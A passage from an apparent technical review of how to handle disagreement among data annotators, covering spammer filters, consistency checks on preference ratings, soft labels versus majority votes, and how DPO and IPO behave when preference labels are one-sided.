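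| Method | Ana, the careful dissenter | Ben, who always answers "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the eight | 75% | 80% |
| Average kappa | 0.42 | 0 |
| Dawid–Skene | Wrongly flags 31% of harmless messages | Misses every harmful message |
| MACE competence | 0.69 | 0 |
| CrowdTruth, first pass | 0.54 | 0.62 |

### What spam filters removed in practice

Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three of these methods on real spammers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered had kept the spammers' answers and marked who the spammers were. In DICES-350, 123 people judged the same 350 items for harmful language on a three-point scale, and 19 of them were spammers. The other is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their experience of working there on a seven-point scale, and 40 of them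 were spammers.

The researchers scored every annotator with MACE, CrowdTruth or average kappa, removed the lowest scorers, and varied how many they removed. A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the annotators in DICES and 81% in the survey, because those are the shares who are genuine. Removing people improves on that accuracy only if more than half of those removed are spammers. In the survey, no method improved on it, however many annotators were removed. In DICES, kappa and MACE improved on it when they removed fewer than 10% of annotators, and did best at 2% to 4%, but CrowdTruth soon became less accurate than removing nobody.

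Removing more people also distorted the data. For each item, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average label among the annotators they kept with the average among the genuine ones. In the survey, the gap hardly changed while they removed fewer than 5% of annotators, then grew with every method. In DICES, it grew fastest with CrowdTruth, which also reduced the variety of answers most. They conclude that removing less than 5% is best, which is about 6 people in DICES and 10 in the survey. Even a perfect ranking would therefore leave at least two thirds of the spammers in the data.

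Most of the spammers gave a mix of answers much like everyone else's. Those who stood out varied their answers less than genuine annotators did, because they tended to repeat the same one. This is a problem for methods based on the assumption that spam looks random. When the researchers added artificial spammers who clicked at random, average kappa, CrowdTruth and MACE all found them fairly well. When the artificial spammers always gave the most common answer, average kappa and CrowdTruth failed on both datasets. MACE found all of them in DICES but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so spammers who repeated it looked competent.

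The evidence covers only two datasets, and both collect opinions, so the 5% limit may not apply to tasks with right answers. The list of known spammers may also contain mistakes. It came from manual checks that combined attention tests, timing and the labels themselves. Because the checks used the labels, those spammers should have been easier to find from their labels, which makes the poor results more convincing.

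Dissent can also be hard to recognise because one answer reveals little about a person. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, trained a classifier to tell which of four annotators had produced a label and its written explanation. It was right 57.3% of the time with one annotation and 96.4% with the average of 50, compared with 25% for guessing. This suggests that a team should look at many answers before deciding that someone is erratic, although it does not prove that the annotators' opinions were stable, because the classifier relied partly on writing style.

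### Answers with no preference behind them

Keeping every dissenting answer is only worthwhile if the answers express real preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many do not. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, means tuning a model on human preferences.) They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers; many had no opinion and answered anyway.

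Ghafouri and colleagues divide annotations into four types. Each example comes from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses, and shows one person rating the same response to the same prompt more than once.

| Type | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or down-weight |
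| Constructed preference: the person forms a view on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artifact: the task or the reading of it failed | A reply that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, perhaps still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

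They propose four tests of consistency. Asking the same question again later can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of two responses catches people who choose by position. Comparing answers to several questions about one value shows whether a person has a coherent position on it. For a 100-point scale, they suggest treating two ratings as consistent if they differ by no more than 15 points. An annotator's score over n repeated items is then

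(1/n) · Σ 1[|r − r′| ≤ 15]

where r and r′ are the two ratings. Like the repeated labels in disagreement deconvolution, these tests miss a steady misreading, such as taking "helpful" to mean "comforting".

Their evidence that such problems exist is good, but it does not show how common the problems are. They classified 44 repeated ratings in PRISM, all chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, and judged 25 of them to be non-attitudes. All 25 concerned a greeting, a similar courtesy or a factual question. Only four of the 44 concerned contested values, and none of those was judged a non-attitude. This is a weak basis for the claim that people often lack real preferences on the questions that matter most for alignment.

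PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful prompts are, compared the ratings each person gave to pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 cases, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. But four of the seven prompt pairs differed in severity, and the researchers' later analysis found that about 106 of the 673 differences were large and in the direction they expected. The three prompt pairs with equivalent meaning are better evidence of inconsistent rating. For those, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

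### What consistency filtering changed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. They also report that the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the two halves count equally, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

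Both figures rely on a measure of inconsistency that uses no repeated questions. The researchers had three language models sort the prompts into themes such as privacy or self-harm. They then divided the variance of a person's ratings within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that person's ratings. A high ratio counts as inconsistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity. Someone who rates five privacy prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be distinguishing carefully between them, yet would score as less consistent than someone who rates them all 85. The correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, and part of it may come from people who rate everything on a sensitive theme as very harmful.

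The verdict flips come from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly drew panels of five annotators for each prompt and took a majority vote on whether the harm rating passed 50. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels came only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, compared with panels drawn from everyone. The 18.6% appears to add these together, since 28 is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If so, removing the less consistent half changed the verdict on about 11% of prompts. A flip also doesn't show which verdict was right.

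Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators improves a reward model, and they call this an open question. Their results show only that such a filter would change the data and make the harm labels stricter. The filter might do this by removing careless people who underrate harm, or by removing people who hold a more lenient view. Age, race, politics and the other traits the study examined hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so a team could not tell which had happened by checking those traits in the annotators it dropped.

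### Repeated items and attention checks

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat so that people are less likely to remember their earlier answers. For a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each, repeating 5% adds $250. They also want at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which at a 5% rate means each person must label at least 300 items.

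Twenty repeats give only a rough estimate of an annotator's consistency. Someone who would repeat 75% of their yes-or-no answers will usually match on 11 to 19 of the 20, while someone clicking at random will usually match on 6 to 14. A strict cut-off would also remove many ordinary people if the repeated items were contested, since annotators in *Consistency is Key* matched their own answers only about three quarters of the time on such items. Repeating some clear items too is therefore better. Contradictions on clear items suggest carelessness, while contradictions only on contested ones suggest an unsettled view.

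Repeated items don't catch the spammers that Fleisig and colleagues could identify, because those spammers, like Ben, answer with perfect consistency. To catch him, a team needs attention checks, which are test questions with obvious answers, and the correct answers have to vary. If five of ten checks are plainly harmful messages, Ben fails those five. A random clicker has about a 5% chance of passing at least eight of the ten, compared with 99% for someone who gets each check right 95% of the time.

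Attention checks measure whether someone is reading, so they can separate Ana from Ben without using her opinions. This works only if nobody would reasonably dispute the answers. If a team uses messages on which 90% of people agree, it will fail some of the people it wants to keep. Genuine annotators also fail checks for innocent reasons, and Fleisig and colleagues recommend combining checks with other signs, such as the time spent on each item. Passing a check also doesn't establish that a person has a settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed.

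### Asking annotators to stand by their reasons

In VariErr, a dataset from Weber-Genzel and colleagues, annotators explained their labels and later judged everyone's explanations. This method evaluates individual labels rather than annotators. A minority label is kept if at least one person who gave it still accepts their own reason. Removing the explanations that their own writers had rejected raised agreement from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Keeping only the explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised it to 0.69 instead, but that rule is again a majority vote.

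The method can distinguish a slip from a view that the annotator still holds, but not from an answer withdrawn because the annotator changed their mind or deferred to the other annotators after reading their reasons. One item stated that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and asked whether they could cost as much as $5. An annotator answered that the first statement ruled this out and later withdrew the answer, although two of the other three annotators found the reason acceptable. VariErr counts the answer as an error. The method can also miss mistakes by people who misunderstand the instructions, because they will tend to approve their own answers.

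Substitutes that take less work are much less reliable. Weber-Genzel and colleagues used several methods to rank all 878 labels from most to least suspicious, then counted the errors in each method's top 100. A random ranking would have about 15. Ranking by low average confidence during training, the measure from *Dataset Cartography*, gave about 24. GPT-4, which read the explanations, found 46, and counting approvals from the other annotators found 47. Even with the best of these rankings, deleting the top 100 would have removed more labels that annotators stood by than errors.

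The four annotators each spent about 41 hours on the 500 items, or roughly 20 minutes of combined work per item. They were trained and worked on one task, and nobody knows how well the method would work with hurried crowdworkers. A team could save money by asking for explanations only where annotators disagree.

### Models that allow for groups

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) changes one assumption of MACE by giving each item a right label for each group of annotators instead of a single right label T. The groups may be based on traits such as age, gender or education. The model assumes that a person who is trying gives their own group's label. If many people in Ana's group flag the same 25 messages, the model treats this as the group's view and no longer lowers her competence.

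The researchers tested NUTMEG on 150 simulated annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group. Its competence scores had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators matched its assumptions. Everyone in a group held the same opinion, and spammers answered at random, unlike the spammers Fleisig and colleagues could identify.

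NUTMEG needs far more annotations per item when a group is small. With five annotations per item, it recovered 92% of the right labels for a group that made up 30% of annotators. For a group of 10%, it needed more than 15 annotations per item to do as well. If five annotators are assigned to each item at random, 59% of items will have nobody from the smaller group. When only one member has labelled an item, the model has little evidence for telling that person's mistake from the group's view.

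On real data, Ivey and colleagues trained models to predict how people in each group would label new items. Models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted politeness ratings better than those trained on labels from MACE, majority voting or the unmerged answers, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues suggest that differences of opinion about offensiveness in those data did not match the groups they used. NUTMEG still cannot distinguish a lone dissenter within a group from a spammer.

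If a team does not know which groups its annotators belong to, it can cluster them by how they label. *Beyond Majority Voting*, for example, clusters them by agreement. But annotators who always answer "harmless" agree with one another perfectly. Unless the team has already removed them, they could form a group of their own, and a group-aware model could then rate them as highly competent.

### The order of the checks

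The cheapest checks that do not depend on opinion should come first, because spammers distort every later comparison between annotators.

1. Before collecting labels, add attention checks with varied answers, repeat some clear and some contested items, offer an "unsure" option, and record how long people take. It is hard to add any of this later.
2. Remove people who clearly fail the attention checks, preferably when a second sign, such as implausibly fast answers, points the same way. Keep their data in a separate file so that others can test the decision.
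3. Look at the repeated items. Remove people who often contradict themselves on clear ones. If someone is inconsistent only on contested items, keep their answers, perhaps with less weight, and check whether the question needs rewriting.
4. Score the remaining annotators with MACE, or with NUTMEG if several members of each known group labelled the same items. Use the scores to choose whose work to read, not whom to delete. Without other evidence against people, stop before removing 5%, and check how far each removal moves the average labels.
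5. Ask for explanations on the items that still divide people, and let annotators withdraw their own mistakes. Keep the minority labels that they stand by.

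## Merging several annotations into one label

After a team has dealt with careless annotators, it still has several answers for each item, but ordinary training code takes only one. Teams usually pick that answer by majority vote. They could instead train the model on the share of annotators who gave each answer, or train it to predict each annotator's answers separately. Training on the shares usually makes a model's confidence more realistic on contested items, but it improves accuracy much less.

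### Three ways to use a two-to-one split

Suppose two of three annotators call a post hate speech and the third calls it offensive but not hateful. The possible labels are hate speech, offensive and normal. If t_k is the target for label k and p_k is the model's probability for it, the usual training loss is

L = −Σ_k t_k log p_k

The table compares a confident model, which gives the three labels 95%, 4% and 1%, with a divided one, which gives them 66%, 33% and 1%.

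| Method | Target | Loss of the confident model | Loss of the divided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | (1, 0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| Soft label | (0.67, 0.33, 0) | 1.11 | 0.65 |

When the label is the majority vote, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more certain of that label, whereas with a soft label the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the split among annotators.

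A per-annotator model has one shared network and a separate output, or head, for each annotator, trained only on that person's answers. If the first two heads give "hate speech" 95% and the third gives "offensive" 95%, each has a loss of 0.05. The average prediction is about 65% hate speech and 34% offensive, so the model has learned both how the annotators split and which label each one chose.

Training a model with a single output on each answer separately has the same effect as training it on a soft label. The confident model's losses on the three answers are 0.05, 0.05 and 3.22, which average 1.11.

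Majority votes from small panels distort the split among annotators less than this example suggests, because a model learns from many similar posts. If two thirds of all annotators would call such posts hate speech, a panel of three will vote that way 74% of the time, and a panel of 25 will 96% of the time. A model trained on votes of three therefore learns a probability fairly close to the actual two thirds.

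### The CIFAR-10H experiment

The best-known evidence for soft labels comes from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). Peterson, Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 judgements of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, about 51 per picture, and called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10H. They trained eight kinds of network on these pictures, once with soft labels and once with the original single labels, then tested them on collections increasingly different from the training pictures. In the most distant one, ImageNet-Far, the "deer" included ibexes and the "horses" included zebras.

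Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 pictures and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far. The loss on ImageNet-Far improved more, from 2.9 to 1.8, largely because the networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when they were wrong.

Training on each picture's own split of human answers worked better than using the average split for its class. In a second experiment, Peterson and colleagues started with networks that had already learned CIFAR-10, trained them further, and measured how well they predicted human answers to new pictures. For one network, DenseNet, the loss was 0.59 after further training on single labels, 0.39 with class averages, and 0.32 with each picture's own split.

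The gains against deliberate attacks were weaker. The researchers tried an attack that changes every pixel slightly, in a single step, to raise the loss. Accuracy under this attack averaged about 25% with soft labels and 21% with single labels, and soft labels improved accuracy for five of the eight networks. An attack that repeats the step many times cut accuracy to 1% with soft labels and 0% with single labels. Soft labels slowed that attack but did not defend against it.

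### What later work found

The most common of the 51 answers for a picture can differ from its original label, so some of the improvement in CIFAR-10H could have come from correcting labels. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated this effect from that of soft labels. They collected about six annotations per image for some of MNIST's handwritten digits and for some artificial digits, which a model had made by blending two digits and had also labelled. They then trained small networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on soft labels.

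The table shows the accuracy gains, in percentage points, for a network called LeNet. An image counts as contested if its annotators were not unanimous.

| Images | Gain from the new majority labels | Further gain from soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten, agreed | −0.4 | +1.6 |
| Handwritten, contested | −0.2 | +2.9 |
| Blended, agreed | +14.8 | +4.0 |
| Blended, contested | +4.4 | +4.4 |

Relabelling helped a great deal where the original labels were poor, and soft labels added a few points in every case. The larger benefit was that the model's confidence better matched how much the annotators agreed. KL divergence measures how far a model's probabilities are from the share of annotators who chose each label, with zero being a perfect match. On handwritten digits that annotators disagreed about, it fell from 1.66 with majority labels to 0.67 with soft labels, but it hardly changed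 on digits they agreed about. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that results for digits and small networks may not carry over to natural photographs or language.

Evidence from language tasks is similar, at least on confidence. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, used 3,113 sentence pairs, each with 100 annotations of whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Soft labels cut the KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.136. Accuracy rose from 76.9% to 77.8%, which could be chance. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) also reports a closer match to annotators with soft labels than with majority votes (KL divergence of 0.36 versus 0.57).

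Kohli also tested label smoothing as a substitute that needs no extra annotations. It takes a little probability from the majority label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. The best setting reached a KL divergence of 0.175, which gave over half of the benefit. But smoothing adjusts every item's label by the same amount, so it makes a model less overconfident in general without teaching it which items people disagree about. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, and no higher than 0.49 with any amount of smoothing.

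A team may not have to retrain a model to get realistic probabilities. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a model trained on majority labels for the severity of cyberbullying, with five annotations per comment. Adjusting the model's probabilities with a formula fitted to the share of annotators who chose each label closed 67% of the gap between its error and the lowest error possible. Training the model on these shares as well raised the figure only to 70%. Even a formula fitted to the majority labels closed 58%. These figures measure the overall match to the annotators' shares, which is also what smoothing improved most. They therefore do not show that adjustment can identify the contested comments.

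### The HateXplain study

Soft labels did little to improve accuracy on real hate speech. In HateXplain, three annotators each labelled 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 42.6% of the contested test posts, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. If disagreements had been spread evenly across the three possible pairs of labels, that group would have contained about a third of the contested posts.

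The researchers trained three versions of BERT, a language model from 2018: one on majority labels, one on soft labels and one on individual annotators' answers. The per-annotator version had a head for each of the 106 annotators with at least 50 training posts, and it averaged the outputs of all the heads to make its prediction.

| | Majority vote | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
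| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on contested posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on posts split between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy on contested posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on posts split between hateful and offensive | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

Soft labels and majority votes gave slightly different accuracy on contested posts, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The per-annotator model was less confident in its errors but made more of them on contested posts. Keeping the disagreement in the training data therefore did not make the model more robust on those posts.

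Some of the gap between agreed and contested posts comes from scoring rather than training, because the correct answer for a contested post is the majority view of the three annotators who disagreed about it. Suppose two thirds of all annotators would call a certain kind of post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. When a panel of three splits over such a post, its majority is "hateful" only two thirds of the time. A model that always gave the most common answer among all annotators would score 67% on these posts, so 58% is closer to the best possible result than it looks. Soft labels can also restore little information with panels of three, because the majority votes stay fairly close to the real shares.

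The poor results with separate heads are also weaker evidence than they seem. A head may have learned from as few as 50 posts. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that averaging the heads merges the annotators' views again and can erase a minority view that individual heads had learned. Averaging 106 heads probably also lowers the model's confidence in its correct answers, so low confidence in its errors does not show that it is well calibrated.

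The researchers checked whether annotators disagreed because someone had misread the post. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels, so the researchers measured each pair's overlap by dividing the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. They did this for posts where the only dispute was between hateful and offensive. Among pairs who gave different labels, 58.2% had an overlap above 0.5, and some had highlighted exactly the same words. The average overlap was 0.586 for pairs who disagreed and 0.568 for pairs who agreed, a difference that could easily be chance.

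This suggests that many annotators noticed the same words but drew the line between offence and hatred in different places. They may hold different values, or the instructions may not have defined hate speech clearly enough, and three anonymous annotators per post are too few to tell which. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the solution has to come at the annotation stage, for example by using a five-point scale of harm or recruiting annotators from the groups that the posts target. These ideas are reasonable, but the study did not test them, and results from one dataset and one type of model cannot rule out that better training methods would also work.

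### When merging makes a model more robust

Merging also has theoretical support. Cheng and Duchi (2026), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that training on merged labels can find the best classifier in situations where training on raw labels cannot. They use "robustness" to mean that training still works when the model is too simple to represent how people's answers vary, rather than that the model resists attacks or shifted data.

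Suppose a model predicts whether a message is harmful only from the number of insults in it, using P(harmful) = σ(a + b · insults). A third of the messages contain no insults, a third contain one, and a third contain ten. The best rule is to flag every message with an insult, because most annotators find such messages harmful.

| Insults | Annotators who say "harmful" | Model trained on raw or soft labels | Model trained on majority votes of 101 |
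|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 46% | 20% |
| 1 | 55% | 48% | 64% |
| 10 | 60% | 61% | Over 99% |

The formula cannot fit a jump from 40% to 55% followed by a smaller rise to 60%. With raw labels, its best fit gives messages with one insult a probability of 48%, so the model wrongly passes them. Majority votes over many annotators turn the three targets into roughly 0, 1 and 1, which the formula can separate. The model then classifies all three kinds of message correctly, but its probabilities no longer resemble the annotators' shares.

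Cheng and Duchi call a training method consistent if, with unlimited data, minimising its loss also brings the error rate down to the lowest possible. For a large family of common losses, they show that raw labels can lead a linear model to a rule almost unrelated to the best linear one. This can happen even if the best linear rule gives the most common answer to every item. Majority votes fix the problem, provided that

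- the annotations of each item are independent draws from the same distribution,
- each item has a single most common answer,
- some model of the chosen type gives that answer to every item, and
- the number of annotations per item grows without limit.

The last condition matters a lot in practice. In the example with insults, majority votes from panels of three or even 25 still leave the model wrong about messages with one insult. The paper's general guarantees for finite panels are also weak. For one standard loss, with no assumption about how contested the items are, the guarantee for 1,000 annotations per item covers only classifiers whose error rate is at least 34 percentage points above the best. Cheng and Duchi describe such bounds as conservative, and far fewer annotations are enough when most items have a clear majority.

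Annotators' errors may also not be independent. If the whole panel misunderstands a dialect in the same way, adding more annotators who share that misunderstanding will only make the wrong label look more certain.

The paper also covers merging without a majority vote. If a model has to rank three or more items from single pairwise comparisons, no convex loss is consistent for the ranking rule the paper studies. Merging at least as many comparisons as there are items into frequencies, which record how often each item won, makes a simple squared loss consistent.

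A more flexible model could fit 40%, 55% and 60% directly, so the labels would not need to be merged. In Cheng and Duchi's summary of earlier work, training on raw labels makes better use of the data when the model can represent all the uncertainty, while merging is safer when it cannot. Large neural networks can usually represent more of the uncertainty than a linear model can, but they can still represent disagreement about rare kinds of item poorly.

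### Which safety rules a majority vote erases

The theory assumes the goal is to recover the most common answer. In safety work that goal is disputable, because a majority vote can erase a rule that a smaller group of annotators applies consistently. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried to identify such rules in DICES-350, a dataset of chatbot conversations.

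A language model first marked which concepts from a list, such as "model: changing the subject", appeared in each conversation. The researchers then learned a set of simple rules from each demographic group's majority labels. Each rule labels a conversation unsafe if certain concepts occur together. They compared each group's rules with rules learned from the overall majority vote. Most groups had rules of their own that identified conversations the group labeled unsafe but the overall majority labeled safe. A model trained on the majority labels would not learn to avoid the responses in those conversations.

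Comparisons between groups show what such rules can look like. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials tended to find this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which annotators with a college education called unsafe and those with a high school education or less called safe.

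Some minority labels had causes other than differences in values. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although the task was to judge the chatbot's response. Others disagreed about whether changing the subject is an adequate reply to a harmful message, which the policy did not make clear. Keeping every minority label would have preserved the misunderstandings along with the differences in values.

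Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to those of the majority. But the method's rules can only mark a conversation as less safe, so it cannot find a group that considers the majority too strict, and adding every group's rules would make a chatbot more and more cautious. The researchers also used every annotator's answers, including those of the known spammers in DICES-350, so a few of the rules may reflect careless answers. The results are useful for finding disputes that a team should discuss, but they don't establish which side should win.

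### When to merge and when to keep the split

Merging works best when a question has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. On CIFAR-10, for example, majority voting halved the error rate. A soft label would keep those mistakes as slight uncertainty, even though the right answer is clear. Merging also makes sense when the model is very simple, or when the team needs only the most common answer and has a clear majority on nearly every item.

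The split in annotators' labels is worth keeping when people consistently disagree and someone will use the model's confidence, for example to decide which posts a human moderator should see. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that in such cases the share of annotators who chose each label is the correct training target, and that training on these shares improves calibration. This is persuasive once a team has removed slips and fixed unclear instructions, because until then the shares reflect mistakes as well as opinions.

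A majority vote also fixes the threshold at 50% before training. A platform for children might want to hide any post that a third of people find harmful. The platform could set that threshold after training if the model were trained on soft labels, but a model trained on the majority votes of large panels would score a post that 35% of people find harmful much like one that nobody finds harmful.

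Separate predictions for each annotator are worth the extra effort only if the team will use them separately, for example to report how different groups would judge a response. If the team will average them anyway, soft labels are simpler and need less data per annotator.

The team should store the original answers, with an anonymous code for each annotator, whichever labels it trains on, because it cannot recover them from a majority label. It can still merge the answers later, and it can use them to evaluate the model against individual answers, as disagreement deconvolution does.

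### How many annotations a distribution needs

Suppose 70% of people find a message harmful. The second column below gives the standard error, the typical gap between the share of a panel that finds it harmful and the true 70%.

| Annotators | Standard error | Chance that all of them agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26 points | 37% |
| 5 | 20 points | 17% |
| 10 | 14 points | 3% |
| 20 | 10 points | Under 0.1% |
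| 50 | 6 points | Almost zero |

Three annotators therefore show little about a single item, and more than a third of such messages would look uncontested. Training needs fewer annotations than this table suggests, because errors in the shares partly cancel out across similar items.

Kohli measured this by training models on random subsets of the 100 annotations. Ten annotators per item gave 87% to 95% of the improvement in KL divergence. Learning which items are most contested took 20 to 50 annotators. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) similarly reports little gain beyond 20 annotators when estimating how polarised opinions are. In the experiment with digits, about six annotations were enough for large gains in calibration. However, each annotator answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for all ten digits, which provides more information than a single label.

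Datasets with about three annotations per item can't support precise claims about disagreement. In *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, Inoshita (2026) estimated the share of a classifier's errors that no model could have avoided on GoEmotions, which averages 3.4 annotations per item. The estimate ranged from 38% to over 100%, depending on the statistical method. Only the claim that at least a third of the errors were unavoidable held up under all of Inoshita's checks.

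If the goal is only to predict the most common answer, it may be better to spend the money on labelling more items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, with a large budget, labelling new items can be better than relabelling the same ones, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options.

A team that wants the distribution of annotations can save money by concentrating on contested items. Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of the pictures accounted for most of the human uncertainty. With 10,000 items, a team could collect three annotations for each and seven more wherever the first three disagree. If they disagree on 40% of items, the total is 58,000 annotations, compared with 100,000 for ten on every item. The team should also collect seven more for a random sample of the items on which the first three agreed, since some of those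 will be contested too.

The shares for the contested items should come only from the seven later annotations. Suppose 95% of people would give the same label to an item, but its first three annotators happen to split two to one. Counting all ten answers would give that label an average share of 86.5%, which would make the item look more contested than it is.

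## Removing ambiguous or contradictory preference pairs

People who compare two responses often disagree, and some teams delete the contradictory comparisons before training. This removes real mistakes, but it also removes evidence of how strong a preference is, because a reward model estimates that strength from the share of people who chose the other response. Some filters have still improved models' average scores, but those scores would not show most of the harm predicted mathematically.

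### What the minority contributes

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B to the same prompt, and 70 prefer A. Let Δ be A's score minus B's. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average loss is

L(Δ) = −0.7 log σ(Δ) − 0.3 log σ(−Δ)

The slope of this curve is σ(Δ) − 0.7, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = 0.7. That puts the gap at ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If the team keeps only the majority verdict, the loss is −log σ(Δ) and its slope is σ(Δ) − 1, which is negative however large the gap is. Widening the gap always improves the fit, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. (Merging repeated votes distorts the gap too.)

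Many datasets have only one judgment per pair, so the contradictions are between similar pairs. Suppose 1,000 prompts each come with a detailed response and a brief one. One annotator judges each pair, and the detailed response wins 700 times. A reward model that can tell the responses apart only by length will learn the same reward gap of 0.85 for every prompt. A filter that deletes the pairs least consistent with the model will then start with the 300 pairs in which the brief response won.

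| Pairs deleted | Wins for detailed and brief | Best-fitting gap | Implied share who prefer detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 and 300 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 100 | 700 and 200 | 1.25 | 78% |
| 200 | 700 and 100 | 1.95 | 88% |
| 300 | 700 and 0 | No limit | 100% |

With more than two responses, the contradiction can be indirect. The scores are finite exactly when, for every division of the responses into two groups, somebody preferred a response in the second group to one in the first. If one group won every comparison with the other, raising all of its scores together would always improve the fit. Ford published this condition in 1957, and the statistician Hunter uses it in work on fitting the model.

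If A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, the three comparisons contradict one another, and the best-fitting scores are finite and equal. If a team deletes the third comparison as a mistake, A has never lost and C has never won, so fitting the scores pushes them apart without limit.

A team could instead delete all 100 comparisons of A and B. The reward model's scores for A and B would then depend on what it learned from similar pairs. This loses information, but it is usually safer than keeping the 70 and deleting the 30, which makes the preference falsely appear unanimous.

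### DPO and IPO with unanimous labels

DPO learns the same gap through the language model's own probabilities. Let h be the log-ratio shift, which measures how far training has moved the model from B towards A:

h = log[π(A)/π_ref(A)] − log[π(B)/π_ref(B)]

The DPO loss that Rafailov and colleagues derived is the Bradley–Terry loss with βh in place of Δ. With a 70–30 split, the best shift is therefore h = ln(7/3)/β, or about 8.5 when β = 0.1. That shift multiplies the starting model's odds of A over B by about 4,800.

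Because responses are long, small changes to each token's probability can produce this shift, which sounds extreme for a 70–30 preference. If each response has 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), making each token of A about 2% more likely and each token of B about 2% less likely is enough. Keeping the minority's comparisons limits the shift, but the model would produce B 30% of the time only if β were 1 and the starting model were equally likely to produce either response.

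*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that when everyone in the data prefers A, the shift has no limit and the best-fitting model never produces B, whatever the value of β. The more one-sided the labels are, the less β holds the model near its starting point. One-sided labels are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half of the time, and with only one annotator the labels for a pair are always one-sided.

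The problem arises because DPO and ordinary RLHF both aim at the log-odds of a preference, ln(p/(1 − p)), which grow without limit as p approaches 1. Raising p from 98% to 99% adds 0.70 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.41.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which aims at the probability p itself. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give its loss for one pair, which in the present notation is

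L = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here h is the shift towards whichever response the annotator preferred. The loss is lowest when h equals a fixed target (5 when β = 0.1), and it rises again if training overshoots. If a share p of people prefer response A, some comparisons pull the shift towards A to 5 and the others to −5. The best compromise is a shift towards A of (2p − 1)/(2β).

| Share who prefer A | Best shift with DPO, β = 0.1 | Best shift with IPO, β = 0.1 |
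|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | No limit | 5 |

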